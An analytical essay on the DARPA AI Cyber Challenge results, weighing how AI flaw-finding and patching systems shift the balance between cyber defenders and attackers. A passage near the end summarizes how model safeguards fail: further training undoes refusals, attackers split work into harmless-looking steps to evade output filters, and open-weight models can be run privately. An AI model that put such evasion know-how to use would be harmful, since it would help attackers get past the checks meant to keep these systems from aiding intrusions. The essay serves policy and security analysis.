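# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge results: what they show about cyber offense, defense and misuse

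## What the competition tested and what it found

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year contest to build programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed credits and technical advice. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. On August 8, 2025, DARPA announced that Team Atlanta had won the final and its $4 million first prize. The team's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities.

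The contestants' programs, called cyber reasoning systems, targeted open-source projects. Anyone may read and reuse the code of these projects, and hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it. DARPA and many defenders took the results as proof that machines can patch such code at scale. Others saw a warning, since a machine that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Both interpretations depend on which parts of cyber offense and defense the contest measured.

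### How a flaw becomes an attack or a fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break security. For example, a program might copy an image's caption into a block of memory without checking the caption's length. A caption that is too long overwrites the memory next to the block, which usually crashes the program. An input that triggers a flaw like this is called a proof of vulnerability. It shows that the flaw exists but doesn't give anyone control of the machine.

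For that, the attacker has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw to gain something. Here it would be a caption whose spilled bytes make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Many crashes never lead to an exploit. In the results slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA program manager Carney adapted a line from the magician Teller to say that sometimes a vulnerability is just a bug on which somebody has spent more time than anyone would reasonably expect.

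The defender has more to do than the attacker. Somebody must find the flaw, write a patch, get the project's maintainers to review it and release a new version. Then everyone who runs the software has to install that version, and until they do, attackers can still exploit the flaw in their copies.

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent attacks. For a single flaw, it depends on whether the attacker has a working exploit before users have installed the fix. Finding flaws faster helps whichever side is searching for them, while faster patch writing helps the defender but shortens only one of the defender's steps.

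AIxCC measured how well contestants found vulnerabilities and wrote patches, and it did not ask for exploits. The organizers checked the patches with automated tests and, after the round, their own audits, instead of a maintainer's review. Contestants did not have to release the patched software or persuade anyone to install it.

### The final

The scored round opened on June 26, 2025. For about 143 hours the seven systems ran on Microsoft's cloud while their builders, locked out of the machines, waited. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. The fullest account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who worked from the code of all seven systems and the organizers' database. (The authors include members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organizers, so they are well informed and not exactly outsiders.)

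The competition had 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects written in C and Java. The smallest project, libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, while the network analyzer Wireshark has 4.9 million. In 16 "full-scan" challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32 challenges, called "delta scans", it had six hours to find flaws that a single code change had introduced or exposed, the kind of check a developer would want before merging a new contribution.

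The challenges held 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, basing new flaws on historical ones so that the answers would not be in a language model's training data. DARPA calls these planted flaws "synthetic". A few of the 63 were genuine flaws that turned up while the organizers were preparing the challenges.

The organizers also supplied each scored challenge with at least one harness, a small program that feeds arbitrary bytes into one part of the software, such as its PDF reader. The format comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested open-source projects by fuzzing since 2016. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness.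 Security researchers normally have to work out where hostile data can get in and what counts as a failure, but the harnesses and this definition settled both in advance. The definition also excluded flaws that never make a program fail, such as a missing permission check.

Most of the systems searched for flaws in two ways. They ran many fuzzers in parallel, with language models writing promising starting inputs, and they had models read the code, pick out suspicious places and write scripts to generate an input that would trigger the flaw. When the program crashed, the system compared the crash with earlier ones and submitted it if it was new. A patching component then diagnosed the cause, wrote a fix, rebuilt the program, and reran the crashing input and usually the project's own tests. If the fix failed, the component tried again.

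### How the scoring worked

Teams earned 6 points for a successful patch, 2 for a proof of vulnerability, and 1 for correctly judging whether a bug report was true. The organizers sent out 13 of these reports during the round as machine-readable warnings, eight true and five false. A successful patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organizers had found for the flaw, and the program still had to pass its functional tests.

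The scoring multiplied each submission's points by 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), which starts at 1 and falls to one half at the deadline. A system could also declare that a particular patch fixed a particular crash. If the pairing was correct, the system earned half the combined value of the patch and the crash, plus up to 3 points for linking them to one of the broadcast reports. It lost points if the pairing was incorrect.

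Finally, DARPA multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the accurate share of the submissions that counted as either accurate or inaccurate. Superfluous patches counted against a team, but repeats of a valid crashing input did not.

Take a 12-hour challenge in which a system submits a crashing input after three hours and a working patch after six:

- The input earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points.
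- The patch earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5 points.
- The correct pairing adds half of 6.25, or 3.125, for a subtotal of 9.375.
- Suppose the system also submitted three useless patches. Three of its six submissions were accurate, so r = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, and the score is about 8.8.

With 12 useless patches instead of three, r would drop to 0.2 and the score to about 5.5. The rule penalizes wild guessing heavily but takes only a little off the score of a system that is wrong half the time.

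### Planted flaws

DARPA's results announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final and patched 43. In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final, though DARPA does not specify when the timing started.

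Early reports of the final give 77% of vulnerabilities found and 61% patched. Those percentages are based on 54 found and 43 patched out of 70, the total on Carney's slides. The organizers later recounted and settled on a total of 63, and DARPA corrected its announcement to 86% and 68%.

DARPA's corrected text still contains one error. DARPA writes that teams "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems identified. These percentages don't measure whether every accepted patch would satisfy a maintainer.

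The 54 also combines the finds of all seven systems, and no single system came near it. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, lists 43 finds for the team's own system and 41 for the sixth-placed one, both out of the earlier total of 70. The rules required the teams to publish their systems, but someone who downloads one should expect results closer to a single team's than to the combined figure.

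### Two counts of real flaws

Because the challenges used real software, the systems could also find zero-days, which are real flaws that the maintainers did not know about. DARPA announced 18 of them, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, along with 11 patches. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws during the contest.

Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days, 12 of them patched, across ten projects. Ten are in C and 15 are in Java, and most of the Java bugs exhaust memory or overflow the call stack. The C and Java totals are both higher than in the earlier count, which they do not comment on.

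The seven extra zero-days are not the seven flaws that DARPA struck from its list of planted ones. The contestants found all 25 zero-days, but they evidently found none of the seven struck flaws, because the number of planted flaws found stayed at 54 after the correction. The zero-day count more likely rose because DARPA published its figure within weeks of the round, while disclosure to maintainers was still under way, and the later study drew on the complete database. The count also depends on when two crashes qualify as the same flaw. Nine of the 25 are in a single project, the PDF library PDFBox, and several of those nine have the same symptom.

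### What a flaw cost

DARPA's announcement gives the average cost per "competition task" as $152 and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defined the figure as the "cost per task success (PoV, Patch, SARIF, or a Bundle)", which is narrower than the cost of finding and fixing one flaw. A single crashing input counts as a success, and so does a patch, a verdict on a report, or a pairing of these.

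Running the seven systems in the final cost about $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models and the rest to computing. That is roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. One user would pay less per flaw, because the total covers seven teams that searched the same code and often found the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and found 43 flaws, or about $2,400 each. Third-placed Theori spent $31,800 and found 34, or about $940 each. These figures exclude salaries and development, for which each team had $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of model credits.

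Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. Neither the announcement nor the slides include or explain that number, and it is hard to reconcile with the scoreboard. Even at the deadline, a crashing input earned at least 1 point, a patch at least 3 and a verdict at least 0.5. Before accuracy penalties, the seven teams together had 365 points for crashing inputs, 534 for patches and 37 for verdicts, so they had at most 616 scoring successes of those kinds. Zhang and colleagues count another 91 correct pairings. At most about 700 successes can therefore have earned points, at a cost of at least $500 each.

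The other 1,650 or so must be successes that scored nothing, probably repeated crashing inputs. One malfunctioning system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 of these for a single flaw. If DARPA counted them, they made up about half the divisor and made the average cost look lower.

### What separated the teams

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Patch points | Accurate submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
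| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 171.1 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 101.2 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 110.3 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 77.6 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 54.3 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 14.2 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 5.4 | 43% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta outscored the runner-up by almost 80%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to its system staying in operation, rather than to better AI. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the round's seven phases, respectively. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose 47 harnesses, at about 21 gigabytes each, needed roughly a terabyte of disk. Lacrosse's system never recovered after the machine that coordinated all the others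 ran out of memory. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner's, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches.

The winner had its own scares. Its system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. Team Atlanta also recounts finding, hours before the deadline for changes, that its patching code skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, a shortcut for leaving harnesses alone. The organizers had been putting "ossfuzz" in front of project names, which would have switched off patching altogether. (In the event, none of the final's projects had that prefix.)

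Accuracy decided second place. Theori led Trail of Bits by about seven points before the accuracy multiplier, but bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges lowered its score by 16.3 points. Trail of Bits therefore finished second and won $3 million, while Theori finished third and won $1.5 million.

For these reasons, the ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at security work. A system may have scored low because its methods were weak or because its disk filled up, and the logs are too incomplete to tell which.

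### What ordinary fuzzing could find

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the result needed AI. They ran parallel fuzzing without a language model three times on each harness that led to a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run. The fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

The baseline found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs tend to expect elaborately structured input, which random variation rarely produces, and many of the Java flaws were hangs or memory exhaustion, which fuzzers handle badly. The organizers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, because those challenges were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The baseline also ran under laboratory conditions on harnesses already known to lead to flaws, while the contestants' systems had to divide their effort among as many as eight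 challenges at once.

The contestants found 54 flaws in total, including 32 of the 34 within reach of plain fuzzing. The baseline could not find the other 22, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model can use the code change to work out where to look. Several of the 22, including some in delta scans, also required an elaborate input, such as a spreadsheet file with valid internals or a file path disguised by URL encoding. A model can construct such an input after reading the code, but a fuzzer is unlikely to hit on one. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models, because three teams that had little beyond basic fuzzing and models still found several of these flaws each. The inference is reasonable, though they did not rerun the systems with the models switched off.

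They also estimate that a system running ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent reliably for the whole round would have placed in the top three. Individual systems missed easy flaws for mundane reasons. For example, one flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded valid proofs.

Seven planted flaws went undetected by both the contestants and the baseline. Two were in curl, a tool for transferring data, and reaching them required several steps of encryption or encoding that the models could not complete without error. The other five were in Java code. In PDFBox, one easily triggered hang kept recurring and stopped the fuzzers from reaching the flaws behind it. A system could have patched the hang and continued searching, but none of the seven competing systems tried.

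## The argument that the results favor defenders

DARPA, ARPA-H and the finalists all concluded from the final that automation can shift the advantage to defenders. They argued this most fully in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode released about six weeks after the awards.

Michael Brown of Trail of Bits argued that defenders have long had to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. He thought the contest had finally shown that AI could give defenders enough scale to make up for this, as people had long hoped. Andrew Carney said tools for finding flaws automatically already existed, but "patching is where we really change the game". Kathleen Fisher, who directs DARPA's Information Innovation Office, called the speed and price of the fixes a "technical miracle" and expected the systems only to improve. Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, imagined developers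 working alongside an AI security expert and fixing flaws "ahead of attackers".

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in the agency's results announcement that open-source release would put the tools in defenders' hands immediately. The health agency ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. ARPA-H's Jennifer Roberts hoped to see ransomware attacks across hospitals "become a thing of the past".

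The argument has four premises: AI systems can both find and patch flaws, they do so cheaply and fast, open-source release gives defenders the systems, and fixes then reach users before attackers can act. The contest produced evidence only on patching, cost and speed.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw that caused it. A semantically correct patch removes the flaw and preserves the program's intended behavior. Automated checks can't establish that a patch is semantically correct, because they only replay known crashing inputs and run the project's existing tests.

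Zhang and colleagues measured how often patches that pass automated checks are still wrong. After the contest, they gave two patching agents the 63 planted flaws, each with a crashing input and the crash report. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent built for security patches. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then read the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Claude Code produced such patches for 53 flaws, and 20 of the patches (37.7%) were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced them for 57 flaws, and 26 (45.6%) were wrong.

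One of the wrong patches was for Wireshark. A packet includes a field for its length, which the sender can set to any number. Wireshark also records how many bytes actually arrived, and safe code has to use that count. The agents confused the two numbers, so their patches still relied on one that an attacker controls. The crash report doesn't show which number is which, so telling them apart takes someone who knows Wireshark's code. In other cases, the agents capped an endless loop at an arbitrary number of iterations, which stops the hang but leaves the faulty logic in place.

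The contestants' systems mostly did better than these baselines, and they correctly patched 16 flaws that defeated both agents. But their accuracy varied enormously. Of the patches each team submitted, 83.8% were correct for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits, 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. (These rates cover patches alone, so they differ from the overall accuracy of submissions in the table above.)

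Zhang and colleagues trace the two low figures to bursts of invalid submissions, which also kept Theori out of second place. The systems probably generated many patches in parallel and failed to remove the duplicates. If so, the 23.3% figure reflects how the system submitted its patches more than how often it could repair a flaw. Shellphish's system, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, scored 100%, though it may also have happened to patch easier flaws. The more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticize its own failed attempts.

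### Newer models, easy flaws and hard ones

These error rates needed updating because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an old model by 2026. The more favorable update is Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). In February 2026, the team's Georgia Tech members ran ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws and checked all 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws correctly, or 71%, while Claude Code fixed 33, or 52%, in the earlier test. The comparison probably understates progress, since the earlier figure pools three runs and each 2026 combination ran only once.

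Even so, about 20% of the best combination's passing patches were wrong. The reviewers counted 145 such patches across all ten combinations. The most common fault, found in 55 of them, was changing what the program normally does. Many of the newer agents also repeated the Wireshark mistake. Team Atlanta partly remedied the problem by having three agents each write a patch and a model choose among the ones that passed. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent.

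1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much worse result. For the underlying paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, the company's researchers picked six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the answers in training. The flaws were in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, and every official fix had to change several files, functions or paths through the code.

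The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three ways of working, which ranged from a single try to free exploration. Some prompts were deliberately wrong about the cause or the fix. The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, leaving 6,080. Both models graded every remaining attempt, including their own, and people reviewed the disagreements.

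Only 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behavior, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%.

More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, text from a user could reach a component that executes expressions. The proper fix replaces that component with a restricted version. Both models often filtered out certain characters instead, which blocks the attack they had been shown but leaves the dangerous component in place, where other input might reach it.

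1Password sells security software, and this was its new research team's first project, so it stood to gain from a striking headline. But it has published all the patches and its testing tools. In an October 2026 update, 1Password conceded that its cost limits, default settings and other constraints may have reduced the models' performance. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the researchers did not test stronger models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

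The gap between 71% and 26% seems to come mostly from differences in the tasks. Many of the AIxCC flaws can be fixed by adding a missing check near where the program crashed, and Team Atlanta's agents always had a genuine crashing input to work from. 1Password chose flaws that needed complicated fixes and deliberately supplied bad information. It also tested only six flaws, too few to be representative even with thousands of attempts, and results varied widely among them. The premise holds in part, because AI can now patch a large share of ordinary flaws correctly, but the results don't yet justify merging patches based on automated tests alone.

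### The price of checking

The low cost and 45-minute average that DARPA reports cover only the work up to a patch's submission. Someone still has to check whether the patch is right, and that takes most of the time and money. In the baseline experiment, Zhang and colleagues paid $341 for the two agents' use of the model, then spent two person-weeks reviewing the output, which at a security engineer's salary would cost many times as much.

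1Password likewise paid $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated validation. Those prices exclude the work of confirming that a patch fixes the vulnerability and preserves the program's behavior. In response to the study, Anthropic agreed that patch writing had outpaced verification. It recommended checking patches by running the code rather than just reading it, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

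Fisher's comparison with human labor is therefore fair for writing a patch, but it greatly overstates the systems' advantage in delivering one that a project can trust. Cheap patches can even add to the total work if they arrive faster than anyone can review them.

### From release to regular use

All seven finalists published their systems, which attackers can download too. Trail of Bits also released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. To encourage deployment, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million, which DARPA planned to pay in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 for each finalist. Carney said in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) that teams would have to show that they had actually deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. The $1.4 million doesn't measure deployment, because it is the most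 DARPA would pay if all seven finalists earned the full $200,000.

The published systems are hard to adopt. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large cloud clusters in the final, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small project needs something cheap that works on one machine. A maintainer would also have to pay for language models, connect the system to the project's build process, and decide how its findings become patches for people to review. The systems are also built to use OSS-Fuzz harnesses, which many projects don't have.

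OSS-CRS, an open-source platform that grew out of the contest, is meant to remove these obstacles by giving the systems a common way to run and be combined. Team Atlanta has rebuilt its patching agents, and the model that chooses among their patches, to run on it. The technology has therefore outlasted the contest, but it is still some way from the routine use that Winchell and Fisher described. In their 2026 discussion of deployment, Zhang and colleagues still treat adoption as future work and name no project that regularly runs a finalist's system.

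The zero-days are the most direct test of whether the contest improved real software. The competing systems produced patches for 12 of the 25. Kudu Dynamics reported the flaws to maintainers with help from OSTIF, a nonprofit that funds security work on open-source projects, and the security firm ADALogics. DARPA's announcement gives no count of the fixes maintainers released, since disclosure had only begun. In at least one case, a flaw in PDFBox, Team Atlanta's system wrote a patch without human help. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *PATCHISLAND* that they later found it was identical to the one the maintainer adopted. Matching a maintainer's own fix is a much better standard than passing a test suite, but this is only one patch.

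### Whether fixing keeps pace with finding

Notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos that April (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, describes weekly events at which staff used AI models to search the public code of nine British government departments. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. Some of the flaws were already known. The departments fixed every critical and high-risk weakness that they judged exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. However, the organizers warned that agents generate findings faster than people can validate them.

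The departments have advantages that most open-source projects lack. They own the code, pay the people who fix it, and can postpone other work to deal with security. Anthropic has the same advantages with its own systems, where it fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). AIxCC set out to protect open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

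Anthropic's public ledger shows the maintainers' side of the problem. Since April 2026 the company has run Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself, reports flaws to maintainers, and lists the reports in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked fixed on November 2, only 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked fixed. By that count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

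The true figure is higher. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, out of 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about 12%. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts and found that the 629 includes every released fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while the 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". He adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products, which may help explain why it chose the harsher reading.

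But 12% is still low, and the backlog has grown. On May 22 the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). Between then and November, the share of reports with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

That number looks worse than it is for two reasons. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger in the eight weeks before VulnCheck's count, so maintainers had little time to deal with many of them. Some of the reports are also not about real vulnerabilities. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

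False reports don't count as unfixed flaws, but somebody still has to read them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. Cornelißen recounts that in May, hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

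*An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that maintainers used to get mostly junk from language models and now get high-quality bug reports. Curl may be an unusually hard target because it has already been tested heavily, and it is only one project. Maintainers of other projects have also complained about the volume of reports. Anthropic acknowledged in the spring that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

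Cornelißen ran a much smaller search for flaws, which produced 120 findings in 15 projects, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits this to checking his findings before maintainers see them. He is describing his own service, and maintainers can handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,000, but the result fits the view that verification is the bottleneck.

Anthropic also cautions that many users may not have installed the fixes it counts. Attackers seem to have taken little advantage of the delay so far. VulnCheck found evidence of real-world exploitation for two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the public flaws, but it is weak evidence about the thousands whose details are still secret.

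The defenders' reply is to speed up the rest of the process. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before the company publishes a flaw. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic argues that models can now help write the fixes, and that another model is increasingly likely to find a flaw that one has already found, so keeping it quiet for three months no longer protects anyone.

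The company admits that this may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch of reports, and offer free scanning and access to its models. This help addresses the right problem, but someone still has to review each supplied patch. The new limit also requires a speed that some projects haven't reached under the old one. Anthropic has high- and critical-severity reports that are already past 90 days and still unpublished, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

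## The argument that the same systems help attackers

An unfixed flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Two months after the final, the security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers would soon find such flaws. They listed AIxCC among several signs that AI could tip an already uneven contest fully toward attackers.

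The warning rests on four premises, and different people have argued for each:

- Attack and defense both start with finding a flaw. Zhang and colleagues accept this in the ethics statement of their study.
- An attacker can develop a crash into an exploit. Adkins and her co-authors expect AI to cut the skill, cost and time that this takes.
- Attackers can get the tools. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that no safeguard on a model will prevent it.
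- An attacker needs one unpatched target, while defenders must fix them all. Caleb Withers starts from this asymmetry in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security.

### What the essay says about AIxCC

Adkins and colleagues are wrong on almost every point when they write that the seven teams found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system, in four hours (of compute)". The organizers already knew about the 54 vulnerabilities and had planted most of them. The teams searched 24 projects instead of one system. The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and even the shortest challenges ran for six hours. The new vulnerabilities were the zero-days, of which DARPA had announced 18.

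The mistake matters because much of the essay is about speed. A reader who believed the sentence would think AI had found dozens of unknown flaws in an afternoon.

Most of the argument still holds after the correction, because AIxCC is only one item in a long list. The essay's central claim is that an AI agent only has to beat an expert hacker in at least one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and the actual results still support the claim about scale. The essay also covers benefits to defenders, including companies continuously repairing software before release. It calls these forecasts speculation and allows that AI-enhanced attacks may not develop as people fear.

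### The shared first step

Zhang and colleagues respond to the dual-use worry by pointing out that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. They compare the systems to OSS-Fuzz, which helps defenders as long as defenders can find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. They conclude that publishing the study does more good than harm. They also omit the details of the zero-days. The people handling disclosure keep each flaw private until a fix is out or a standard 90 days have passed.

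The systems' ability to fix flaws doesn't fully answer the misuse argument. Finding flaws doesn't depend on fixing them, so an attacker can run only the part of a system that finds them.

A better reply is that defenders can often search first, as in the contest's delta scans of new code. A flaw they catch before merging a change never reaches users, so attackers can't exploit it.

Defenders have no such head start on code that is already in use. Attackers can also read published fixes, which are code changes that point to flaws, and the contestants' systems did especially well when they had a code change to guide their search. Adkins and her co-authors mention a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of known vulnerabilities from public information. The ability to find flaws from code changes helps protect new code, but it probably also shortens the time users have to install a patch.

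### From a crash to an attack

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, programs used exploits to attack each other's software and defended their own, on an operating system built for the contest. AIxCC moved to real software and dropped the attacks, so its scores are not direct evidence of how well AI can build an exploit.

The zero-days provide some indirect evidence, and most of them look fairly mild. Of the ten in C projects, four are integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Two make the program abort, one leaks memory, and one crashes the program by accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. Only two, in curl and Wireshark, are clearly buffer overflows, the kind of flaw in the earlier image caption example. Even those may be less serious than they sound, because the testing tool uses the same label whether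 a program writes past the end of a buffer or only reads past it, which can leak data but doesn't overwrite anything.

At least ten of the 15 Java zero-days exhaust memory or overflow the call stack. Java normally responds by raising an error, so an attacker can knock a service offline but usually can't take it over. An outage can be serious, for example at a hospital, but the list would be of little help to someone trying to break into the hospital's systems.

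The systems also found more serious flaws among those planted, including command injections, which let an attacker run commands, and path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Ordinary fuzzing had missed several of these. A proof of vulnerability for such a flaw can be close to an exploit, because the input already makes the program do something useful to the attacker. But the organizers chose these flaws, and at least three of the 63 were artificial backdoors labeled with the word "flag", so they are weak evidence of how often a system would find something as serious in ordinary code.

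Memory-corruption flaws usually take much more work to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that lag in security, cites a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Few people can do this, and the study found that their skills stay relevant for only about three years. The 2025 paper argues that AI could remove this labor shortage and produce far more attacks. Frontier models have since begun to build exploits in laboratory tests, so three weeks is best treated as a pre-AI baseline. AIxCC can't show how long exploit development takes now.

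### Who can run these systems

Attackers can download the finalists' systems too, and what the teams spent in the final wouldn't deter a ransomware gang or an intelligence service.

A more serious obstacle for attackers is that the systems were built around commercial language models. About 70% of the teams' model spending went to Anthropic, and nearly all the rest to OpenAI and Google. These companies can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. However, a request to find the input that crashes a program looks much the same from an attacker as from a maintainer.

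An attacker could also switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run privately. Five of the seven systems use a library that lets them switch between model providers, so the change should be fairly easy. It is less clear how well the systems would then work. Two teams trained open models for the contest, but one of them left its models out because commercial models were the safer choice.

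Zhuo and colleagues find that each available safeguard depends on an assumption an attacker can break. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo that. Filters on a model's output fail if the attacker runs the model privately or splits the work into harmless-looking steps. Removing exploits from the training data does not remove the model's general ability to reason about code, which it needs to find new flaws.

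The Chinese developer Moonshot has since tried the last of these, removing cyberattack material from its model's training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model and left the rest, much as Zhuo and colleagues would predict. A developer can make an open-weight model somewhat worse at attacks, at least on one test, but it has to do so before release. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

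The premise about access therefore looks sound for any reasonably skilled group. Restricting the strongest models, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, still gives defenders a head start. That head start is probably short, because open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by months, and its value depends on how much defenders patch in that time.

### One way in, many defenses

The saying that attackers need to succeed only once is true of a series of attempts, but a single attempt usually has to get past several defenses, such as a firewall, antivirus software and staff who watch for odd behavior. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes both points among its nine arguments for each side.

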